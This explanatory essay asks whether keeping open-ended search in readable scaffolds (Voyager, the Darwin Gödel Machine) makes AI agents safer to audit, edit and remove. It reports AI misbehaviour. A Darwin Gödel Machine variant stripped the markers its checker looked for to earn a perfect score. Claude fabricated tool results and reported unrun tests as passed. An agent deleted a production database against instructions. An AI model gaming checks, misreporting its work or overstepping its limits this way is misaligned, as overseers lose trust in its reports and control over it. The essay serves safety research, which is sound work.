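# Keeping Open-Ended Search in Inspectable Scaffolds as a Safety Strategy

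## What is open-ended search, and where in an AI agent can it be kept?

Open-ended search is a process that keeps producing new tasks, skills or designs and has no final goal at which it stops. Biological evolution is the usual example. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers programs that set themselves new problems, keep what they gain from solving them, and use it to solve problems they could not solve before. Most software, by contrast, stops when it finishes the job a person gave it.

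Many recent systems of this kind run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Engineers can keep such a system exploring through instructions in the ordinary code and written prompts around the model, which people can read and delete, or they can train the tendency to explore into the model itself, where people can't read or delete it. Whether the first approach is safer is an open question in AI safety. Answering it requires defining open-endedness and identifying the parts of an AI agent.

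### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of artifacts it produces both novel and learnable. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as an aircraft design, a proof, or a strategy for a game.

Both halves of the definition depend on prediction. The observer sees the artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. The quantity ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t.

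- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected error ℓ(t, T′) is larger than ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, the expected error ℓ(t′, T) is smaller than ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing pure static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer realizes that the picture is uniform noise, nothing new remains. A television that someone keeps switching to random channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels carry no information about the next one. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but could never learn from them, while a student of aerospace engineering could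 do both. An alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand every design but find none of them new.

A system can also stop being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its abilities keep surprising a human observer for about a month of training, and then the novelty levels off.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system could meet both conditions forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure useful information, the minimum an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward. They count an environment as open-ended only if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A fixed row of n slot machines fails this test, because identifying the best machine takes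 at most log n units of information, and a gambler has nothing useful to learn after that. The objection seems right about learning, but the looser definition is probably more useful for safety, since a system that keeps producing surprising behaviour is a problem for its overseers whether or not its scores go up. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the looser definition for that purpose and add that many current systems, such as agents with long-term memory, lie somewhere on a continuum between static and fully open-ended.

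The Hughes definition covers only a system's outputs, not the mechanism that produces them. Two agents could produce the same stream of discoveries even if one searches because a line of code requests something new every few minutes and the other because training gave it a habit of trying new things.

### Model, weights and scaffold

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers learned in training that nobody can read as instructions. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and stored files that determine what the model receives and what happens to its answers. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model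 + Harness", where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model.

The terms "harness" and "scaffold" can be confusing because sources use them differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop. That distinction matters mostly to people who train models. The broad sense of scaffold is enough here, because the question is whether a drive to explore sits inside the model or in the code around it. AISafety.info, an introductory site, draws that line by describing scaffolding as code built up around a language model, which typically doesn't include anything that alters the model's internals.

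The outer loop is the part of a scaffold that repeatedly picks what to try next, runs it, scores it and stores the result. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while the scaffold around it runs or improves. Language models are normally frozen in use, and *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that a model therefore retains nothing from one conversation to the next. If an agent with a frozen model gets better over a week, the improvement must be in its scaffold, most likely in files that a person can open.

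### Voyager, step by step

The standard early example is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built to play Minecraft. The game has no set ending; players dig up materials and craft better and better tools from them. The model was a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, far weaker than today's models, and Wang and colleagues could send it queries but never touched its weights. The outer loop runs like this:

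1. The code collects the agent's situation (inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, health, position) along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed.
2. It puts all this into a prompt, and GPT-4 replies with one next task, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe.
3. The code looks up the five most relevant programs in a skill library and passes them to GPT-4, which writes a new program to carry out the task.
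4. The game runs the program. A second GPT-4 prompt acts as critic and judges whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the error messages and the critic's advice go back to GPT-4 for another attempt, up to four in all.
5. A program that works enters the skill library, indexed by a short description of what it does. A task that fails four times goes on the failed list. Either way the loop returns to step 1.

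A reader can locate this agent's drive, meaning the code and prompt text that make it keep seeking new things. Part of it is the line "while True" at the top of the loop, which programmers use to mean "repeat forever". The rest is in the prompt behind step 2, which Wang and colleagues print in full. That prompt includes the sentence "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible" and, later, the rule "The next task should be novel and interesting." It also limits the search by instructing GPT-4 to avoid tasks that are too hard for now and by ruling out building, planting and trading, which the critic could not confirm because it reads only text.

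Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. Those agents were instructed to explore the world and get as many items as possible, but two of them, ReAct and Reflexion, made hardly any progress. The comparison is rough because they lacked several of Voyager's parts, but it suggests that an instruction to explore does little unless something turns it into a sensible next step.

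Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing one part of Voyager at a time. When they replaced the task-proposing step with random choices, the number of items discovered fell by 93%. The random tasks came from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so each was achievable in principle. A fixed, handwritten list of ten steps towards mining a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's own proposals.

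The 93% drop measures the effect of choosing the next task well. The random version still pushed the agent to do new things by giving it a new task every round, but the tasks no longer came in a useful order. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to tasks that may be too hard out of sequence. For example, an agent told to craft an iron chestplate before it owns a pickaxe will fail and move on. The experiment didn't test how GPT-4 would behave if nothing in the scaffold asked for new tasks, so it doesn't prove that the exploration came from the prompt.

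### A drive that training leaves behind

The older way to make a program explore works through training. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions and receives a score, the reward, and training adjusts its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This breaks down when rewards are rare. A program that earns a point only at the far end of a maze may never reach it, and so never learns. Researchers therefore pay it for novelty as well:

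total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

Here β is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much novelty counts. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the formula as widely used and notes that researchers usually choose a fixed β by hand, though its value can strongly affect what the program learns.

The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) mention 1/√n from earlier work, where n is the number of times the program has been in a given state. With β at 0.5 and no task reward, the program receives 0.5 on its first visit to a room, 0.25 on the fourth and 0.05 on the hundredth. Counting fails in games with rich images, where the same screen seldom appears twice, so Burda and colleagues instead train a network to imitate a fixed, random one on the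 screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the size of the imitation error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones. With this bonus and no task reward, their agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

Such a bonus usually shrinks during training, as the world becomes familiar. *Never Give Up* (2020) is an exception, because its bonus does not fade and so always partly drives the learned behaviour. Whether or not it fades, the bonus is calculated in the training program and acts on the agent by changing its weights. Developers then deploy the weights without the training program. Deleting the bonus formula after training does not change the agent, because the habits it reinforced are already in the weights.

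An experiment in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) shows this fairly directly. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with a curiosity bonus as its only reward, then fixed its weights and tested it on levels it had never seen. On Level 3 it covered an average distance of 319, compared with 42 for an agent trained from scratch on Level 3 for more than three times as long. On Level 2 it covered only 32. Pathak and colleagues suspect the scenery was the cause, since Level 2 takes place at night and the other two by day. The habit of exploring therefore persisted without the bonus, but it was brittle. Distance is also an imperfect measure of the drive to explore, because an agent that has only learned to jump over enemies will get further too.

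A habit in the weights lasts if nobody trains them further, but more training can erase it. When Pathak and colleagues continued the training on Level 3, still with curiosity as the only reward, the average distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass, and everything before the obstacle was familiar, so the bonus dropped to almost nothing and the learned behaviour decayed. Researchers now use the same kind of bonus to train language models to explore while they reason, as in *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025).

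### Code, text and weights

Between them, Voyager and the Mario agent show three places where a drive to explore can sit.

The first place for open-ended search is code, as in Voyager's endless loop. Code runs as written whatever the model outputs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, relies on this. Its outer loop keeps picking an earlier version of the agent from an archive and requesting a modified copy.

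A drive can also be kept in text that the model reads. Text is as easy to open and edit as code, but it controls the model less reliably. The model may follow a sentence fully, partly or not at all, and the result can vary between runs because the model's output is generated partly at random. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes dividing the agent between text and code, with its policy in readable prose and exact operations such as tests in scripts. Some of the text can also come from the agent's own activity. For example, Voyager's lists of completed and failed tasks grow as it plays and steer what it tries next.

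Open-ended search can also be kept in the model's weights, but nobody can read an instruction in them that makes the agent explore, and correcting them costs far more than correcting a prompt. Hugging Face explains that a developer can fix a bad prompt in a running agent by editing the text and redeploying it, while a mistake in what the model sees during training means training it again.

Real agents mix all three. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers moved abilities from the weights to the prompt and then to the harness, and describes these stages as "layered rather than mutually exclusive". The paper is about abilities, but the point also applies to drives. Voyager prompts GPT-4 for tasks that are "novel and interesting" without defining either word, so GPT-4 relies on its training to interpret them. Hughes and colleagues see this as a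 main reason why language models suit open-ended search, since training on vast amounts of human data lets them capture human notions of what is interesting.

Even in this readable agent, some of the steering happens out of sight, in GPT-4's weights. If someone deleted both the sentence about discovering diverse things and the rule about novelty, the loop would still prompt GPT-4 for a next task every round, and GPT-4 would choose one according to the tendencies in its weights. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager without its skill library, without its critic and with random tasks, but they did not test it with both instructions removed.

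## What is the safety argument for keeping the search outside the model?

The argument starts from the source of an AI agent's agency, its ability to decide how the world should be different and to make and carry out plans to change it. Owen Cotton-Barratt stated this argument most clearly in *On the future of language models* (2023). He was writing about agents in general, but most of what he wrote also applies to open-ended search, because an agent that keeps finding itself new tasks has to choose, plan and carry them out.

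### Three places agency can come from

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model that has only learned to continue human text is not an agent. If a system built from one acts like an agent, the agency came from at least one of three places: the model is imitating a person or character from its training text, training selected for agency, or a scaffold supplies it.
2. Imitation is mostly a side issue, because it probably won't produce especially competent agents unless people try hard to get them.
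3. Selection is dangerous. Agency helps with almost any task, so training that rewards success at a task probably rewards agency as well, and nobody should expect to understand the goals of an agent that arises this way.
4. An agent that gets its agency from a scaffold is transparent by construction. The scaffold gives the model a written goal, asks for plans and feeds the answers into new prompts. The model works through its plans in ordinary language, which gives people read access to them. The goals and sub-goals are text too, which gives people write access.
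5. Scaffolds are a good enough substitute that developers could agree to give up the dangerous kind of selection.
6. Developers should therefore avoid selection pressure for agency (the tendency of training or automated search to favour whatever raises the score, including traits nobody specified) and, as far as possible, let high-level agency enter only through the scaffold.

Premise 1 fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026. Companies now train many of their models to use tools and finish long tasks, so the models have usually undergone some selection for agency before anyone writes a scaffold. Cotton-Barratt expected such mixtures of trained and scaffolded agency and conceded that they weaken his case. If a system's top-level agency came from selection, it might have reasons to misrepresent its own thoughts, which would make the readable text less trustworthy. The value of a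 transparent scaffold therefore depends on how the model inside it was trained.

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post disputed premise 2, arguing that an imitated agent could be as competent as the most competent people in the training text, and that people are not safe. The commenter's example was Joseph Stalin, who was not well aligned with the needs of Soviet citizens. The commenter added that societies at least have long practice in controlling human-like agents, for example through salaries and law enforcement. The objection seems fair, and it gives a second reason to care about what is in the weights, because a model's ability to imitate Stalin would be stored there.

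Cotton-Barratt acknowledged a limit to premise 4. People can read what he called the system's conscious thoughts, which are the ones it writes down, but not the process inside the model that produces them. He hoped that this process would be much less agent-like than the whole system. He gave no reason for this hope at that point, but it gets some support from his earlier point that a model does only limited computation for each word or part of a word it outputs, which leaves little room for new thinking. If that is right, the system would probably have to work out any long plan in text. He also expected there to be so much text that people would need to automate some of the reading.

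### What developers may and may not select for

Cotton-Barratt turned the conclusion into tentative norms, which cover both the training of models and the automated design of scaffolds.

| What developers optimise | Acceptable | Unacceptable or suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Training for helpful, truthful answers in local ways | Training for effectiveness at "holistic external things" |
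| The scaffold | Some automated testing of designs on a wide variety of tasks | A lot of automated testing on one fixed task or cluster of tasks |

He did not define "holistic external things", but he seems to have meant things like building a company that makes a lot of money, which he gives elsewhere in the post as an example of an open-ended task. Training a model to be honest would be fine under these norms, and he thought finetuning (further training of an existing model) was probably a good tool for it.

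The norm about scaffolds is less obvious. If a program tries thousands of scaffold designs and keeps whichever makes the most money in a simulated market, the winning design might be good at making money in a way that none of its messages spell out. Cotton-Barratt says that testing on a wide variety of tasks is safer because it probably can't select for agency towards one particular end.

That reasoning works less well for open-ended search. Testing on a wide variety of tasks probably does protect against a hidden fixed goal, but a hidden general tendency to seek out new things could help on many different tasks, so such testing might favour it. Cotton-Barratt's premise that agency is generally useful supports this concern.

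One commenter objected to the norms because he or she thought the division between scaffolding and finetuning was too coarse. The commenter gave the example of a model trained to suggest steps in mathematical proofs, which the proof checker Lean then verifies. Such a model hardly needs to be interpretable, because Lean rejects bad proofs. Cotton-Barratt replied that examples like this looked to him like subcategories of finetuning or scaffolding, but he agreed that they differ from the case that worried him, in which agency enters through finetuning.

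The commenter is right that finetuning isn't dangerous in itself, but the norms already account for this, because they depend on what the training rewards. For example, a developer might train a model to propose tasks for Voyager, the Minecraft agent. Scoring each proposal on whether it is clear and achievable would be local training, while scoring the model on how much the agent discovers over a week would be training for a large outside goal. The weights change in both cases, but only the second score gives the model a reason to steer the whole search. The norms give no cut-off for the many cases in between, such as scoring proposals over an hour of play.

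The other objection was to using machine learning to find the most effective scaffold, a possibility Cotton-Barratt raises in the post. A commenter wrote that this "should be forbidden" because it would turn a readable scaffold into another black box. Cotton-Barratt took the danger seriously, as the norm about fixed tasks shows, and he accepted that a purely optimised scaffold would be unlikely to stay transparent. But a full ban looks too broad, because it would also rule out a search limited to designs people can follow. Such a search is one of his replies to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods using more computation keep overtaking hand-built ones.

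The commenter's worry does show that something can be outside the model without being understandable. An automated search might keep an odd phrase in a prompt because it raises the score. The phrase would be easy to read and delete, but nobody could explain what it does to the model.

### A parallel argument about language agents

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. It defines a language agent as a language model plus files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in natural language, with a program that determines how the model uses them. Voyager is one example, but the paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident has a written backstory and a growing file of memories, from which a language model writes a plan for the next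 day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes, and anyone who opened his file could have seen why.

They argue that this design helps with three known problems in training AI systems.

The first problem is that designers find it hard to express a goal as a score. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that designers could tell a language agent in English to put the red brick on the blue one, and that GPT-4 doesn't interpret flipping the brick as following that instruction.

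Trained systems can also score well in training while learning the wrong goal. Agents that learned to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys when placed in a world with plenty of them. A language agent could work out that extra keys are useless once it has enough to open the chests.

Finally, a language agent's goals and plans are sentences in a file that people can read, whereas nobody can read a neural network's reasons from its weights. The model underneath remains hard to interpret, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that human neurons are too, and people still explain each other's behaviour by their beliefs and desires.

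They also estimated how much this reduces the risk of catastrophe from people losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. They start from four probabilities by Joseph Carlsmith: that safe AGI is much harder to build than comparable unsafe AGI (0.4), that some of these systems meet inputs that make them seek power (0.65), that this permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). Each assumes that the earlier ones came true, so the total is their product:

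0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

If language agents cut the first and third numbers tenfold and halve the second, the total falls to 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%. With more modest cuts of 50%, 25% and 50%, it is about 1.9%, almost forty times higher. The reductions are judgements that no experiment supports. They also include a guess about how widely developers will adopt language agents, so they don't measure the safety of the design alone.

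Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the same weak point Cotton-Barratt conceded. Suppose an advanced future model, which they call GPT-10, develops its own goals and writes a party plan that secretly serves them. They think this is unlikely because the scaffold doesn't tell the model that its answers control an agent. The model also keeps no memory between calls, so it would have to store a long-term plan in the agent's files, where people could read it.

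A commenter replied that training a model on long tasks in effect teaches it that it is part of an agent, and predicted that companies would train special versions for agent work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that they were defending one design, and that less safe designs didn't refute their argument. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but the commenter's prediction has largely come true. This undercuts the risk estimate, which depends on what developers build.

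The argument also applies less well to open-ended search than to the Lego example. "Put the red brick on the blue one" describes an end state that can be recognised with common sense. Voyager's instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible has no end state, so the model has to decide what counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves expected language agents to struggle with tasks that require experimentation, and open-ended search is largely experimentation.

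The paper's central claim covers only catastrophes in which humans lose control. Yum objected that agents that reliably do what they are told are easier for malicious people to misuse, so building them may reduce safety overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of Yum's concerns, but that the claim was about loss of control. Yum's objection applies to scaffolds in general, because whoever holds an agent's files can rewrite its goals.

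### Auditable, editable and removable

The benefits of a readable scaffold are grouped together in both arguments. For open-ended search, it is more useful to split them into three claims that experiments could each refute.

- The search is auditable if people who read the scaffold and its stored files can tell what the agent is after and roughly what it will try next. The claim fails if an agent keeps pursuing something that appears nowhere in its code, prompts or files. It also fails if reviewers with full access predict the agent's next tasks no better than reviewers who have seen only its past behaviour.
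- The search is editable if changing a line of code or a sentence changes what the agent looks for in the way the editor intended. The claim fails if the agent carries on as before, or if the edit causes large changes that the editor didn't want.
- The search is removable if the agent stops seeking new things once someone deletes the parts of the scaffold that ask for them. The claim fails if the same model, with the same tools and the same opportunities to act, goes on exploring anyway.

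A test of whether open-ended search can be removed could easily give a false pass. Deleting Voyager's endless loop would end its exploration, but only because nothing would call GPT-4 again, which would stop the agent's other behavior too. A fair test leaves the loop running and deletes only the requests for novelty.

A search can be auditable, editable or removable without being all three. An instruction can be clear to a human reader but have little effect on the model, so the scaffold is easy to audit but editing it changes little. An agent might also explore caves when the prompt mentions caves and forests when it mentions forests, but still explore something when the prompt mentions nothing. Its search would then be editable but not removable. An odd phrase that an automated search leaves in a prompt can be removed, but nobody can audit it.

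### Limits in code and requests in prompts

Edits to code are much more reliable than edits to text. In Voyager, the code ends a task after four failed attempts, whatever GPT-4 writes. But the ban on building and trading is a sentence in a prompt, so GPT-4 could ignore it.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, offers both kinds of limit. Users can write instructions for the model, or they can add hooks, which are commands that the program runs at fixed points regardless of what the model outputs. Anthropic says hooks provide "deterministic control". In Anthropic's example, a script checks certain commands before they run and blocks any that contain "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. But the script blocks only what its author anticipated. It would miss "rm -r -f", which does the same thing, because that command doesn't contain the exact text "rm -rf".

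Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, measured how often agents follow a rule that exists only as text. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 software projects and added one line to each project's instruction file, requiring a short marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. They wrote the rule in four styles and ran each combination three times. A session counted as compliant only if every function had its marker.

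Claude Opus 5 followed the rule in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 72% when the rule was a direct instruction to 17% when it was a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). Two open-weight models, running in a different harness, complied in less than 21% of sessions with every wording. Lower compliance with prohibitions is a safety concern because people tend to write safety limits that way, although the difference for Opus 5 was small enough to be chance.

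These rates come from one harmless rule, with one sentence per style, and forgetting a comment is not defiance. Agents may take a rule against deleting data more seriously, but they may do worse when a rule tells them to stop working. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four models never complied with project rules that required rejecting a contribution, even when the prompt included the exact rule.

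Text can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of threat episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it had. The remaining violations are good evidence that a prompt doesn't guarantee compliance. Adding a second model as a guard didn't stop every violation either. Three general-purpose or decision models let through 10% to 17% of violations, and a guard trained for the job let through about 8%. A check outside the agent's model is therefore still probabilistic if another model does the checking.

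Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on prompts "Pretty Please policy enforcement". Her example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told not to change anything. She recommends access controls that the agent cannot bypass. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, called FORGE. In the paper's tests, agents restricted only by prompts leaked data in all five attack trials. FORGE formally guarantees that the agent will follow the policy, provided two conditions about the system hold.

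Baracaldo also explains that a program can enforce a precise rule, such as a list of forbidden words, but a vague one, such as preventing hateful speech, needs a model to interpret it. An open-ended search has rules of both kinds. Code can cap the number of tasks, cut off the internet or end the run at midnight, but it can't enforce "novel and interesting" or "nothing that would upset people". Overseers would most like to limit the choice of what is worth trying, but hard limits mostly can't control that choice.

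### Control against creativity

Even a perfectly enforced edit may not have the intended effect, because the rules of an open-ended search shape its results only indirectly. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the problem at three levels. The designer has an ideal objective, which includes not causing harm. The algorithm has explicit incentives, which actually drive the search. Any learning agents the search produces have their own incentives.

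A readable scaffold shows people an AI agent's explicit incentives but not what those incentives will eventually produce, so being able to read the rules of a search isn't enough to support the audit claim. Biological evolution is an example. It explicitly rewards only survival and reproduction, not intelligence, yet it produced human beings. People have desires such as hunger and sex, which once served survival and reproduction but now often don't, as obesity and birth control show. Someone who knew evolution's one rule at the start could not have predicted any of this.

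Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets conditions but can't specify products. They imagine two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that would make good weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, and progress probably suffers. Voyager has a small version of this trade-off, since the ban on building kept the agent's work checkable but excluded a large part of the game.

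The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads didn't solve it and devastated other wildlife. Ecoffet and colleagues also doubt that tight control is always desirable, because much of what people value, including art and justice, came from humans departing from evolution's incentive. They make few confident recommendations and instead propose experiments. One is a benchmark in which a search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Another runs a search for a while, splits it into copies with different random seeds, and measures how far the copies drift apart. Scaffolds around frozen models suit the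 second experiment well, since a developer can copy the stored files, restart the loop several times and compare what each copy searches for.

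## What did an agent that rewrites its own code show about inspecting the search?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code around a frozen model. It stores every working version of itself along with the change that produced it, so people can trace how the search reached any result. That makes it a good test of the claim that people can audit a search kept outside the model. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for most real changes, so the agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries each change and measures the result on coding tasks.

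### One round of the search

The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then went like this:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive, using a formula.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as an issue report, like those that programmers file for each other.
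3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which produces a child.
4. The outer loop tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best performers go on to a larger set.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. The loop discards the rest.

The agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but it had no access to the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, which people wrote and only people could change. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed because their computing budget was limited, not for safety. They explain that letting the agent evolve the rules too could have required exponentially more computation.

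Step 2 is useful to an auditor because it describes the next change in plain English before the agent makes it. The auditor can also read the prompt for this step, which forbids "while True" loops, the construction that keeps Voyager running, because an agent could get stuck in one.

### Editing the rule that picks parents

The formula in step 1 gives every agent in the archive a weight:

weight = s × h

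s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + number of children)

The score is the share of tasks the agent solved, from 0 to 1, and only children that can still edit code are counted. The factor s favours agents that perform well, and h favours agents with few such children. The loop picks each agent with probability equal to its weight divided by the total for the archive, excluding agents with a perfect score.

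Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four children. Agent B solves 30% and has none.

- Agent A has s = 0.5 and h = 1/5 = 0.2, so its weight is 0.100.
- Agent B has s = 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119 and h = 1, so its weight is 0.119.

The loop picks A with probability 0.100/0.219, or about 46%, and B with probability 54%. B is the weaker agent, but it is more likely to be chosen as the parent because no agent has been built from it yet.

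The drive to explore is mostly in h, and a developer can turn it down or up by changing that one term:

| Rule | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|
| weight = s × h (original) | 46% | 54% |
| weight = s (h deleted) | 81% | 19% |
| weight = s × h² (h squared) | 14% | 86% |

Anyone can work out the effect of these edits before running anything, which isn't possible with Voyager's request for "novel and interesting" tasks. But the formula only determines which agent gets modified next, and o1 and Claude determine how it gets modified.

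The follow-up system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), includes a real edit of this kind, which replaces the fixed 0.5 in s with the average score of the three best agents so far. Under the old rule, an agent that scored 0.9 got only 3% more weight than one that scored 0.8 with the same number of children, because s flattens out well above 0.5. If the top three agents score 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the new midpoint is 0.85 and the advantage grows to 65%. The search therefore keeps favouring better agents as the archive improves.

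### What the search achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems in Python projects, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ordinary engineering. For example, the agent learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

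They also ran versions with one part changed. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search, so they are higher than the 30.7% on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The loop always picks the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

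The last two rows are edits to the exploration rule, and both had the effect a reader of the code would expect. Without an archive, one bad modification left the search with nothing better to return to. Always picking the highest scorer would also have ruled out the path that led to the best SWE-bench agent, since two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents. This is decent evidence that people can edit a search when the drive to explore is in code. The differences on Polyglot are probably not luck, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

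Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run with either self-improvement or the archive removed. Studying how such a search behaves in general is therefore expensive. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running copies of a search and measuring how far they diverge, which would cost roughly $220,000 for ten full runs on this benchmark. Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $5 on Polyglot, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

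The prompt for o1 included the benchmark's private tests, so o1 could have given the agent answers to write into its code. Zhang and colleagues read logs and modifications and found no sign of such cheating. They also tested the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, where it scored 28.9% and the first agent scored 14.2%. This second check is probably stronger, since memorised SWE-bench answers would not help on Polyglot.

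### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment the agent did cheat. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later relied on it as proof that its changes worked.

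Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix the problem of made-up tool calls. The scaffold detected these by putting special markers in the record of every real call. When the model made up a call, it imitated the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the call was fake. An agent could earn up to one point per task for having no fake calls, and up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The agent had instructions not to change the markers, and it couldn't see the code that checked for them.

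In a run of 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the checker. Its ancestors had tried, among other approaches, deleting made-up tool results from the model's text. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had rewritten the logging code so that the records no longer contained the markers the checker looked for. The checker found nothing, although the model could still make up tool calls.

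The paper's appendix says only that Zhang and colleagues "observed" the hack and prints the lines of code that changed, without describing how people noticed. Sakana AI credits the archive with letting the developers trace every change and catch the problem quickly. Neither account explains why someone opened version 114. A perfect score after two modifications would have been a good reason to look, but that is a guess.

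The stored lineage was valuable once somebody inspected it. It narrowed the possible causes to two sets of edits and showed exactly which lines had changed. It also preserved versions that didn't cheat, such as 96, so the search could continue from them. But the lineage didn't alert anyone to the cheating, and the cheating version received the highest automatic score. Sakana AI acknowledges that more work is needed to stop the system from attempting this kind of cheating.

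The edit looks like harmless tidying. Its comment describes it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", and a programmer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved it. An auditor therefore has to understand how the scoring works as well as what the agent's code does.

It is also unclear whether the model was trying to cheat. It broke an explicit instruction, which could suggest that it was, but it couldn't see the checker, and a careless rewrite would have earned the same perfect score. Selection pressure doesn't depend on intent, because the loop rewards a score however the agent got it.

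Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking happened more often when they didn't hide the checking code from the agent. So although people need to be able to read the whole scaffold, it's better to hide the part that scores the agent from the agent itself.

### Letting the agent edit how it improves

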